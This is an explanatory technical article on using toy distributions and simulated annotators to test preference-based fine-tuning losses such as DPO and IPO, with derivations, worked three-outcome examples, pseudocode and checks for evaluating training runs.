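# Toy distributions for testing preference-based fine-tuning objectives

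## Learning from pairwise preferences, and why known distributions are used to test it

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, a person (or, increasingly, another model) picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the one picked. Developers usually do this after fine-tuning the model on example answers, partly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

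The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to score responses so that the scores match the comparisons. They then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss function, computed directly on the pairs, could replace both steps. This method, DPO, spread quickly. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* traces it from the Zephyr-β model of October 2023 through Llama 3 Instruct to the preference data behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 in 2025, and lists many variants.

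It is hard to tell on a language model whether any of these losses works as its derivation says it should. Some researchers therefore try them first on a toy testbed, a small artificial problem in which the experimenter sets the true preferences, the starting model and the comparison data. Because all three are known, the experimenter can calculate the result a loss should produce and compare it with the result of training.

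### Policies, preferences and divergence

A policy, written π, is the model under training, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A real model's distribution covers every possible text, but a small example can use a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed starting model. In this example, it gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.3 and C 0.5. The new policy starts as a copy of π_ref, and training then changes its probabilities.

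A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. It does not record how strongly the annotator preferred y_w. The same two responses can also appear in another pair with the labels reversed, because annotators disagree with one another and sometimes change their minds.

DPO needs an assumption about where these choices come from, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule, which psychologists know as the Luce choice rule. In the version that Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, work with, the annotator carries an implicit preference distribution p* over responses and prefers A to B with probability

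p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)).

Let p* be 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Then A beats B two times in three, B beats C three times in four, and A beats C six times in seven. The annotator's preferences are almost the reverse of the reference policy's probabilities, so the policy has to change to match them.

The same rule can be written in terms of rewards. If each response has a reward r equal to log p* (natural logarithms throughout), the probability of preferring A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In the example, the rewards differ by log 2, about 0.69, and σ(0.69) is two thirds, as before. The probability depends only on the difference in reward, so adding ten to every reward would not change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that whether real annotators follow the rule is an empirical question.

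The last ingredient is a measure of how far the policy has moved. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighting each response by the new policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

A policy that swaps the reference probabilities of A and C, giving 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has a divergence of 0.5 log 2.5 + 0 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.27. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of log 5, or about 1.61. The divergence is zero only when the policy and the reference assign the same probability to every answer.

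### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

RLHF looks for the policy that earns a high reward without straying far from its starting point. For a prompt x, it maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses y drawn from π. The number β is the regularisation strength, the price of each unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty at all. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a restraint the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

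This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the divergence puts both terms under one average, and dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average, under π, of

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β.

Now define the normalising constant Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all responses. With it, the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and the distribution

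π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide, so π* is the best policy. The result is older than DPO. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove it in half a page, and Lambert goes through it line by line.

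In the example with β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by exp(r), which equals p*, gives 0.12 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.05 for C. These add up to Z = 0.26, and dividing by Z gives 0.46 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.19 for C.

With a language model nobody can do this, because Z is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round the difficulty by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

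r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry rule needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the term β log Z(x), with the same Z, and in the subtraction it cancels. What remains is

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

The reward has vanished from the formula too. The probability of a human choice now depends on two policies, one of them fixed. DPO puts the trainable policy π in the place of π* and fits it by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters under which the observed choices are most probable. Writing h for the difference of log-ratios,

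h = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ),

the DPO loss is the average of −log σ(βh) over the pairs in the dataset.

### What β does, and why only the gap counts

The log-ratio gap, h, measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference policy does. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so h is zero and the loss is log 2 on every pair, whatever β is. If A beats B in two thirds of a very large number of comparisons, the loss on that pair is lowest when σ(βh) equals two thirds, which happens at h = (log 2)/β. So although β only multiplies h, a larger β makes the optimal gap smaller and keeps the policy closer to the reference. This effect is considerable in the three-response example.

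| β | A | B | C | Gap between A and B | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.247 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.346 | 0.192 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.260 | 0.048 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 6.93 | 1.60 |

In the row for β = 5, the policy still produces C far more often than A, although the annotator prefers A to C six times in seven. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) stresses that DPO's decisions depend on ratios of policy to reference probabilities, not on raw probabilities. Relative to the reference, A has become more likely and C less likely, and β times the difference between their log ratios exactly equals the annotator's log-odds of preferring A to C.

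Because the loss on a pair depends only on the gap between its two responses, a bad policy can have the same loss on that pair as the best policy. Suppose a policy gives A a probability of 0.04, B 0.03 and C 0.93. A is four thirds as probable as B, just as in the best policy for β = 1, so both policies have the same gap and the same loss on the pair A and B. Yet the first policy nearly always produces C, the response that the annotator likes least. Only comparisons that involve C can give the two policies different losses.

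For the same reason, β offers a weaker guarantee than the original objective suggests. That objective contains a KL penalty, but the DPO loss does not, so any restraint on the policy acts through the gaps on the pairs in the dataset. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that near the starting point this restraint amounts to a squared penalty on the gap, averaged over the compared responses, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence corresponds to the same penalty averaged over responses from the policy itself. The two agree well while the policy stays close to the reference but can differ once it moves away.

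Tang and colleagues write three well-known losses as different functions of β times the gap h. DPO uses a logistic curve, identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared error, and SLiC uses a hinge, which falls to zero once the gap is large enough. An experimenter who can calculate the correct gap can therefore examine the whole family of losses with the same tools.

### Why use a distribution that is already known

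If a language model fine-tuned with a new loss scores poorly, it is hard to tell why from the score alone. The loss may be wrong, the preference pairs may have been uninformative, the optimiser may have stopped at a poor solution, or the judge may have scored the model incorrectly.

The choice of judge alone can move a result by several percentage points. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries with those of a rival method. DPO won 47% of the comparisons when GPT-4 was asked only for the better summary, 54% when it was also asked for concision, and 58% with human judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that such biases can distort whole rankings of models, for instance by disadvantaging models trained on text with less formatting. The training data also affect results. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), repeated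 rounds of DPO did worse on out-of-distribution prompts when the pairs stayed fixed than when the responses improved between rounds.

Tuning may be the most misleading of these causes because its effects are easily mistaken for a difference between objectives. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight objectives under one protocol. One of them, ASFT, has no β in its original form. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on a summarisation task by 43.4 percentage points. Once every method had its best settings, all eight scored between 87.2% and 92.6% on that task, and many advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared.

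Their study is also the best evidence that careful work on language models can isolate a cause. On models of seven and eight billion parameters, losses that compare the two responses with each other still beat losses that score each response separately. But to show this, they had to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method in each setting, and even then they used toy experiments to support their explanation of the difference.

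A more basic obstacle is that the right answer is usually unknown. Rafailov and colleagues could measure the true reward in their experiment on film reviews because a sentiment classifier had supplied the preferences. For summaries and dialogue, they note, "the ground truth reward function is not known". There are also too many possible responses to list and check one by one. Dumoulin and colleagues ran a modest language experiment with 32,768 comparisons, but its vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and maximum length of 50 tokens allow about 10^224 sentences.

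With three responses and a known p*, an experimenter can separate the possible causes of a bad result. Suppose a training run at β = 1 ends with A at 0.80, where the formula gives 0.46. The experimenter can replace the sampled choices with the exact Bradley-Terry probabilities and train again. If A now settles at 0.46, the sample caused the error. If it stays at 0.80, the cause is either the optimiser or a model that cannot represent the answer, and trying a longer run or a more flexible model will show which. If the run reaches 0.46 but that is not the result anyone wanted, the problem is in the objective, and tuning will not fix it. No judge is needed, since the comparison is between two short lists of numbers.

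The practice began to develop in late 2023 with two papers. Azar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had argued theoretically that DPO could ignore its reference policy, and they used problems with three actions to demonstrate this and to test IPO, their remedy. Dumoulin and colleagues, largely from the same laboratory, studied what preference training recovers from an annotator and tested their formulas on a known one-dimensional density. Tang and colleagues reused the three-action problem within months.

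To test an objective this way, an experimenter writes down a distribution, programs an annotator that labels pairs according to it, and calculates before any training where the objective should end up. It then helps to change one thing at a time, starting with the regularisation strength, followed by the target margin, the choice of pairs and annotators, and finally the model. The model matters because a neural network, unlike a table of three numbers, cannot change each probability separately. The experimenter then takes the findings that hold up and tests them on a language model, where the right answer is unknown.

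## How to build a test distribution and a simulated annotator

Dumoulin and colleagues describe their experiments as a three-step recipe: define a distribution over a limited range of outcomes, have a program (the simulated annotator) label pairs according to that distribution, and train the learner on the labels alone. The experimenter has several choices at each step.

### Choices at each step

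The set of possible outcomes matters most, because it determines how the experimenter can find the right answer. With three outcomes, a computer can calculate the normalising constant Z exactly by summing over them. If the outcomes lie on an interval, it can approximate Z closely with a fine grid. If they are sequences of tokens, Z is infeasible to compute unless the problem has special structure.

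The implicit preference distribution, p*, should differ clearly from the reference policy, since otherwise a loss that changes nothing would appear to work. It should also give every outcome some probability, because the reward is log p*, which is minus infinity when p* is zero. Alternatively, an experimenter can skip p* and choose a preference probability for each pair directly, as with the preference function in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). The probabilities of preferring y to y′ and y′ to y only have to add up to one. This allows cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. No p* can produce a cycle under the Bradley-Terry rule, so if the preferences contain one, the experimenter has to define the right answer in some other way.

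The annotator can label pairs randomly, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, or deterministically, by always picking the outcome with the higher p*. Pairs can also be built without an annotator. In an experiment with 100 actions, *RLVF* (2024) drew the preferred action in each pair from one distribution and the rejected action from a shifted copy of it. The reward that explains such pairs is the log-ratio of the two distributions, and the reward fitted to 100 million pairs matched this prediction.

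The pairs come from the proposal distribution. It can be uniform or the reference policy, which is a common choice for language models. In both cases the data are offline, meaning they come from a fixed source. In online training, the current policy produces new pairs as it changes.

Training normally starts from the reference policy. With few outcomes, the simplest model gives each outcome its own logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls this the tabular softmax parametrisation and notes that many earlier papers use it. Training can then set the probabilities to any values that add up to one.

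### A density with two peaks

Dumoulin and colleagues used the numbers from −10 to 10 as outcomes and gave their annotator the density

p*(x) = 2/5 · N(x; −2.5, 0.25) + 3/5 · N(x; 2.5, 1.0),

where N(x; m, s) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, cut off at the ends of the interval. The left peak contains 40% of the probability and the right peak 60%. But the left peak is so narrow that it is also much taller, with a height of about 0.64 against 0.24. The Bradley-Terry rule compares heights, so this annotator prefers −2.5 to 2.5 eight times in eleven, although a random draw from p* is more likely to land near 2.5. With continuous outcomes, it is easy to confuse the two.

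The experimenters drew 32,768 pairs uniformly from the interval and had the annotator label them by the Bradley-Terry rule. They then trained a network to give each number x a reward r(x), using the loss −log σ(r(x_w) − r(x_l)), where x_w is the preferred number and x_l the rejected one. The network had four hidden layers of 64 tanh units. They trained it for 8,192 steps with Adam, gradually lowering the learning rate from 0.0005 to zero. This first experiment had no reference policy or β, so it tested only whether the comparisons were enough to recover p*.

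Dumoulin and colleagues exponentiated the reward and divided it by an approximate normalising constant, which gave a curve that closely follows both peaks of p*. The raw reward differs from log p* by a constant. They judged the match by plotting the curves, which is reasonable in one dimension but gives no number to compare with other methods.

Most of the pairs carried little information about the peaks. The points within two standard deviations of either centre cover a quarter of the interval, so only about one pair in 16, or roughly 2,000 pairs, had both points there. About 650 pairs had one point in each peak, and these give the most direct evidence of the peaks' relative heights. In the tails, the annotator is almost deterministic and prefers 9 over 10 about 999 times in 1,000. Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that they had a lot of data for a one-dimensional problem, so the experiment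 shows that recovery is possible, but not that it works with little data.

### Why the network recovers the density

Their Theorem 1 explains the result. Suppose that the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry rule with distribution p* over a set of outcomes S, that the model predicts the annotator's choices with σ(r(x_A) − r(x_B)), and that the proposal distribution gives every pair of outcomes in S a positive probability. Then the expected loss reaches its global minimum when exp(r(x)) is proportional to p*(x) for every x in S.

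The proof is short. Apart from a term that does not depend on r, the expected loss is the KL divergence between the annotator's choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over pairs. Setting r = log p* makes the two sets of probabilities agree on every pair, so the lowest possible average is zero, and any other solution must also agree on every pair. Because σ always increases, this requires

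r(x_A) − r(x_B) = log p*(x_A) − log p*(x_B),

or, after rearranging,

r(x_A) − log p*(x_A) = r(x_B) − log p*(x_B).

The left side depends only on x_A and the right side only on x_B, but they are equal for every pair, so both equal some constant C. Then r = log p* + C, and exponentiating gives the theorem.

The lemma behind the published proof also assumes that neither function takes the same value twice. A density with two peaks violates this assumption, but the argument does not need it. For a finite set of outcomes, the condition on the pairs is stronger than necessary, because if the data include comparisons of A with B and B with C, the two differences add up to the difference between A and C.

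If the reward is the log-probability of a policy, the constant disappears too, because the probabilities have to add up to one, and the best policy is p* itself. For DPO, the same argument leads back to the best policy of the previous section, proportional to π_ref · p*^(1/β), which Dumoulin and colleagues checked on the same density for three values of β. For this they needed a policy over an interval, and they used an energy-based model,

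π(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where a network of the same size computes E(x). They first fitted it to a broad normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, which served as the reference policy. Z cancels in the DPO loss, so the experimenter needs it only to plot or measure the result.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the minimum, so a test run has to examine both gaps.

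### Random or deterministic labels

Randomness in the labels reveals how strong a preference is. An annotator that always picks the better outcome gives the same labels whether p* is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) or (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). In *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024) prove more generally that, as the noise in the choices shrinks to zero, any increasing transformation of the true density, once normalised, explains the annotator's rankings perfectly.

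The amount of noise matters as well as its presence. Suppose that the annotator adds random noise to log p*(x) for each outcome and picks the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale s, A beats B with probability

σ( (log p*(A) − log p*(B)) / s ),

which is the Bradley-Terry rule when s = 1. An annotator with p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and s = 2 makes exactly the same choices as one with p* = (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) and s = 1. No amount of data can tell them apart, so the experimenter has to fix s, and the learner has to assume the right value.

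Deterministic labels can still be very useful to a learner that already knows the general form of the distribution. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner that receives pairs of samples from an unknown distribution and the annotator's choice from each pair. Suppose the distribution is normal with a known variance and an unknown mean. The annotator always picks the sample with the higher density, which is the one closer to the mean, so each label shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. After n pairs, the learner can narrow the mean to the interval between the nearest midpoints on either side of it, and the width of that interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

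Averaging the samples gives an error of order 1/√n, while using deterministic labels gives an error of order 1/n. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the first error by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. Jourdan and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Their experiments with normal distributions, using up to 10,000 pairs, showed both rates in one dimension. In 20 dimensions, some estimates that agreed with every label were still poor when data were scarce. The best method combined the labels with the likelihood of the samples. Random labels did not help in these experiments, and an estimator that used them did slightly worse than one that ignored them.

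This speed requires that the learner know the family of distributions and that the pairs come from the distribution it is trying to learn. A test of DPO rarely meets these conditions. Jourdan and colleagues leave discrete distributions as an open question, but the three-outcome example shows why they are harder. Deterministic labels reveal only that A is better than B and B is better than C. One sixth of all possible distributions have that order, and more labels cannot narrow them down. Random labels are therefore the right choice for testing whether a loss recovers a distribution, while deterministic labels are useful for testing how the loss behaves when annotators never disagree.

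### Recovering densities in more dimensions

Drawing pairs uniformly soon stops working as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose an outcome consisted of ten numbers, each with the two-peaked density. Only about one uniformly drawn point in a million would have all ten numbers within two standard deviations of a peak, so almost every pair would compare two very unlikely outcomes.

One method for eliciting experts' beliefs uses a normalising flow, a network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through a chain of reversible steps, so that a program can calculate the density at any point. Mikkola and colleagues found that a flow trained on few choices often concentrated its probability on a handful of points or placed it far from the data. They largely fixed this by also rewarding the flow for giving a high density to the points that were chosen.

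They then tested it on known densities with 100 queries per dimension. In each query, the simulated expert ranked five points. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. On a ten-dimensional density with two peaks, the flow had an error of 2.60, compared with 7.31 for a model that fitted a separate normal distribution to each dimension.

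Pairwise comparisons gave worse results than rankings. On a crescent-shaped density in two dimensions, the error after 100 queries was 0.70 with pairs and 0.17 with rankings of five points. This is not quite a fair test, since each ranking of five points contains the results of ten pairwise comparisons.

The second method starts from the winners, the outcomes the annotator preferred. A model trained on the winners alone would not learn p*, because they follow a different distribution. If the annotator in the three-outcome example judges all three pairs equally often, A makes up 51% of the winners, B 36% and C 13%, while p* gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The winners are spread more evenly than under p* because a mediocre outcome still wins against a worse one.

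*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) derives the exact correction for continuous outcomes. For uniformly drawn pairs, the gradient of log p* points in the same direction as the gradient of the winners' log-density, but their lengths differ by a factor that varies across the outcome space. The paper derives this factor for the Bradley-Terry rule. Its method learns the winners' gradient with a diffusion model, estimates the factor from the comparisons, and multiplies the two.

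With 1,000 comparisons per dimension, this at least halved the flow's Wasserstein error on all five densities of up to four dimensions. In 16 dimensions the advantage was small, with an error of 5.00 against the flow's 5.50. The test also put the flow at a disadvantage, because the same researchers had designed it for rankings and for a different type of noise. They had warned that its estimates could become too spread out when it learned from many pairs.

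Both studies made the task easier by using the true mean to choose the pairs. The flow experiments drew a third of the points from a normal distribution centred on it, and the later study centred all its proposals on it when there were more than four dimensions. This is legitimate when testing an estimator, but an experimenter who wants to know how DPO would behave with realistic data cannot assume the proposals are so well placed.

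### What each kind of testbed can show

| Testbed | How to find the right answer | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few outcomes, one logit each | Exact sum | Whether the loss has the intended optimum | Effects of a network that links the outcomes |
| A density on an interval, with an energy-based model | Numerical integration | Whether a network reaches the optimum from sampled pairs | Ranges of outcomes too large to cover |
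| A multi-dimensional bandit | Known reward, with an exact optimum in simple cases | How the result depends on where the good responses lie | The structure of language |
| Short token sequences | A program that scores each sequence | Whether a finding survives in a real language model | The inconsistencies of human judgement |

A bandit problem consists of one decision and a reward for it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses one in which each response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. There are 10^20 possible responses, too many to list, but the reward is the average of a known reward for each token. If the reference policy chooses each token independently, finding the optimum splits into ten separate problems with 100 outcomes each, which a computer can solve exactly.

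Tajwar and colleagues used this bandit to compare two rewards. One was highest for responses that the reference policy rarely produced, and the other for responses that it produced often. They also varied how often the learner replaced its training data with samples from its latest policy. Fresh samples helped in both cases, but old ones hurt much more when the reference policy rarely produced the best responses. Testing only one of the rewards could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about old data.

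The learner in this bandit was given the exact reward, so the experiment could not show what happens when a model has to infer the reward from limited comparisons. Tajwar and colleagues then used language models with rewards based on response length. A program can still calculate the true reward in this setting, but the policy is a real network.

### A three-outcome testbed

The smallest useful testbed has three outcomes, with the same probabilities as before. This pseudocode builds the annotator, trains a policy with DPO and measures the result.

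```
p_star = [0.6, 0.3, 0.1]        # implicit preference distribution (A, B, C)
pi_ref = [0.2, 0.3, 0.5]        # reference policy
beta   = 1.0
n      = 30000                  # number of pairs

target = pi_ref * p_star^(1/beta)
target = target / sum(target)   # [0.46, 0.35, 0.19] when beta = 1

for each seed:
    data = empty list
    repeat n times:
        i, j = two different outcomes, drawn uniformly
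        if random() < p_star[i] / (p_star[i] + p_star[j]):
            append (i, j) to data          # i preferred
        else:
            append (j, i) to data          # j preferred

    logits = log(pi_ref)                   # start at the reference policy
    repeat until the gradient is almost zero:
        pi   = softmax(logits)
        h    = log(pi[w] / pi_ref[w]) - log(pi[l] / pi_ref[l])

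# for each (w, l) in data
        loss = mean of -log(sigmoid(beta * h))
        logits = logits - step_size * gradient of loss

    record pi, KL(pi, target), JS(pi, target), sum(pi * log(p_star))
```

Only six labelled pairs are possible, so a program can count them once and use the counts, or the exact Bradley-Terry probabilities, at every step. Testing another loss requires changing only the lines that calculate the loss and the target.

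### Measures of success

Whether a run looks successful can depend on the measure used. In the following table, the target is the best policy for β = 1, and the expected reward is the average of log p*. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the average of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from target | JS from target | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
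| Target | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.06 | −1.61 |
| p* itself | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.90 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.24 | −0.51 |

The policy that always answers A has the highest expected reward of the four, and the target has the third highest. But always answering A is the furthest from the target by either divergence, further even than the untrained reference policy. Expected reward is still worth recording because it shows whether the policy is improving from the annotator's point of view, but it cannot show whether a loss has restrained the policy as much as it should.

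The KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. For the policy that always answers A, the divergence of the policy from the target is 0.77, but the divergence of the target from the policy is infinite because the policy never produces B or C. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, so it is safer for comparing runs in which some probabilities reach zero. You can't tell from either divergence which outcomes have the wrong probability, so with only three outcomes it makes sense to report every probability as well.

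Reasonable measures can disagree when a distribution has several dimensions. Mikkola and colleagues used Wasserstein distance, but also compared distributions one dimension at a time, using the average difference between the true and estimated probabilities. On a density based on measurements of abalone, their flow had a lower Wasserstein distance than the simple normal model (0.34 against 0.53) but a higher one-dimensional error (0.29 against 0.26). The flow had captured how the measurements varied together, which a comparison of single dimensions cannot detect.

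### Checks before trusting a run

A faulty annotator is the easiest problem to catch. If the share of wins in each pair does not match the Bradley-Terry probabilities, the labels are not worth training on.

Every experiment needs several seeds, since a single run can do well by chance. Mikkola and colleagues repeated their main flow experiments 20 times, and Jourdan and colleagues ran their one-dimensional test 1,000 times. Varying the sampled pairs and the network's initial weights separately shows which of them causes the variation in results.

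The loss curve flattens when the learning rate falls to zero, as it did in the two-peaked experiment, whether or not the model has reached the minimum, so a flat curve does not prove that training has converged. With one logit per outcome, convergence can be tested exactly by checking that each outcome's predicted number of wins equals its number of wins in the data, as it does at the minimum. The loss is also convex in the logits, so runs on the same data should end at the same policy wherever they start. There is no such guarantee for a network, and the best substitute is to train for twice as long and from different starting weights.

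The right number of pairs depends on β. With β = 1, the standard formula for maximum-likelihood estimates gives a typical error in the probability of A of about 0.04 for 300 pairs and 0.004 for 30,000. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the error for 300 pairs to about 0.07, because a smaller β magnifies errors in the estimated reward. Quadrupling the number of pairs should halve the error. If it does not, the error has a cause other than sample size.

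Finally, every outcome has to appear in the comparisons, and each should win some and lose some. With only five comparisons of each pair, C loses all ten of its comparisons about one time in nine. The DPO loss then has no minimum, and the probability of C keeps falling towards zero as long as training continues, although its correct value at β = 1 is 0.19.

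## How to calculate the correct result before training

The target in the three-outcome testbed, π_ref · p*^(1/β), is correct only if the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry rule. A simulated annotator with the same p* could use a different rule to choose between two outcomes, which would change the labels and therefore the policy DPO converges to. To test a loss fairly, the experimenter has to calculate the optimum for that combination of annotator and loss.

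### One formula for many annotators

Dumoulin and colleagues cover many of these combinations by giving each outcome x a score,

Ω_p(x) = f(x) · log p(x) + g(x),

where p is a distribution and the experimenter chooses the functions f and g, with f always positive. The probability of preferring A to B is σ(Ω_p(A) − Ω_p(B)). The annotator's score uses p*, and the model's score uses π. With f = 1 and g = 0, the score is just log p(x), which gives the Bradley-Terry rule.

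Other choices of f can describe more realistic annotators. The probability of a sentence is a product of token probabilities, so long sentences tend to have lower probabilities than short ones. A Bradley-Terry annotator may therefore prefer short sentences even if its own distribution almost never produces them. Dumoulin and colleagues showed this with a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. As a Bradley-Terry annotator, it preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens over sentences of at least 30 tokens about 97% of the time. When they set f to one divided by the number of tokens, so that the annotator compared average log-probability per token, it preferred the shorter sentences only 5% of the time.

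Their Theorem 2 says that if the annotator and the model use the same f and g, the policy with the lowest expected loss is p* itself. As in the proof of Theorem 1, the two sets of scores can differ only by a constant C:

f(x) log p*(x) + g(x) = f(x) log π(x) + g(x) + C.

The g terms cancel, and dividing by f(x) and exponentiating gives

p*(x) = π(x) · exp(C / f(x)).

Both distributions have to sum to one. If C were positive, every exponential would be greater than one, and the right side would sum to more than one. If C were negative, it would sum to less than one. So C is zero, and π equals p*.

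The same steps give the optimum when the annotator and the model use different rules. Suppose the annotator's choices follow from scores s(x), while the model uses f and g. Setting the scores equal up to a constant and solving for the policy gives

π(x) = exp( (s(x) + C − g(x)) / f(x) ),

where C makes the probabilities add up to one. If f is the same for every outcome, finding C just means dividing by the total. Otherwise a program has to search for it. For example, suppose a Bradley-Terry annotator has p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but the loss uses the average log-probability per token. If A and B are one token long and C is two, the optimum is 0.66 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.01 for C. The extra token has cut C's probability from 0.10 to 0.01, although the annotator paid no attention to length.

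Some preferences, such as cycles, do not fit any set of scores. The experimenter then has to minimise the expected loss numerically, weighting each pair by how often the proposal distribution produces it.

### DPO with two different annotators

In DPO, f is β and g is −β log π_ref, so the model's score is β log(π/π_ref). By Theorem 2, DPO therefore recovers p* if the annotator's score is β log(p*/π_ref). Such an annotator favours responses that are less likely under the reference policy than under p* and marks down those that are more likely. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that this could describe people whose preferences already allow for how fluent the responses are.

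A Bradley-Terry annotator's score is log p*, with no reference policy in it. Setting β log(π/π_ref) equal to log p* + C gives the same optimum as before,

π ∝ π_ref · p*^(1/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

The following table compares the two annotators at β = 1. Both have p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the reference policy is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) as before. The "direct" loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with log π as the reward.

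| Annotator's score | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Optimum of the direct loss | Optimum of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p* | 2/3 | 3/4 | 6/7 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) |
| log(p*/π_ref) | 3/4 | 5/6 | 15/16 | (0.71, 0.24, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |

Each loss recovers p* with one annotator but not the other, so an experiment with only one annotator could make either loss look better, depending on which annotator it used.

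The labels alone are not enough to determine which rule an annotator follows. The choices in the second row could also come from a Bradley-Terry annotator whose p* is (0.71, 0.24, 0.05). DPO would end at (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) in both cases, but that would match the annotator's p* in only one of them.

### Changing β on the two-peaked density

Dumoulin and colleagues tested the product formula on the density with peaks at −2.5 and 2.5, using a Bradley-Terry annotator and β values of 1, 4 and 16. The trained policy closely matched the predicted curve at all three values.

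The reference density is the same at both peaks, so for a given β, the ratio of their heights in the best policy depends only on p*. The left peak should be 2.67 times as high as the right at β = 1, 1.28 times at β = 4 and 1.06 times at β = 16. The dip between the peaks should also get shallower as β increases. The annotator prefers 2.5 to 0 about 96% of the time, but at β = 16 the best policy's density at 0 is 93% of its density at 2.5.

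None of these β values is below 1, so the sweep doesn't include a setting that exaggerates the annotator's preferences. Language-model experiments often use much smaller values. At β = 0.1, the left peak should be about 18,000 times as high as the right, and any error in the estimated reward becomes ten times as large in the policy's log-probabilities. The formula still holds with unlimited data, but a trained network would probably match it less closely.

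### Calculating the three-outcome result

For a Bradley-Terry annotator at β = 4, multiplying the reference probabilities by the fourth roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (0.88, 0.74 and 0.56) and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the first row below.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

No value of β gives exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Under p*, A is twice as likely as B, which requires a β of about 0.63, and B is three times as likely as C, which requires a β of about 0.68. Setting β = 0.65 gives (0.60, 0.31, 0.09), which is close enough that someone who plotted the results for many values of β might easily conclude that DPO recovers p* once β is tuned.

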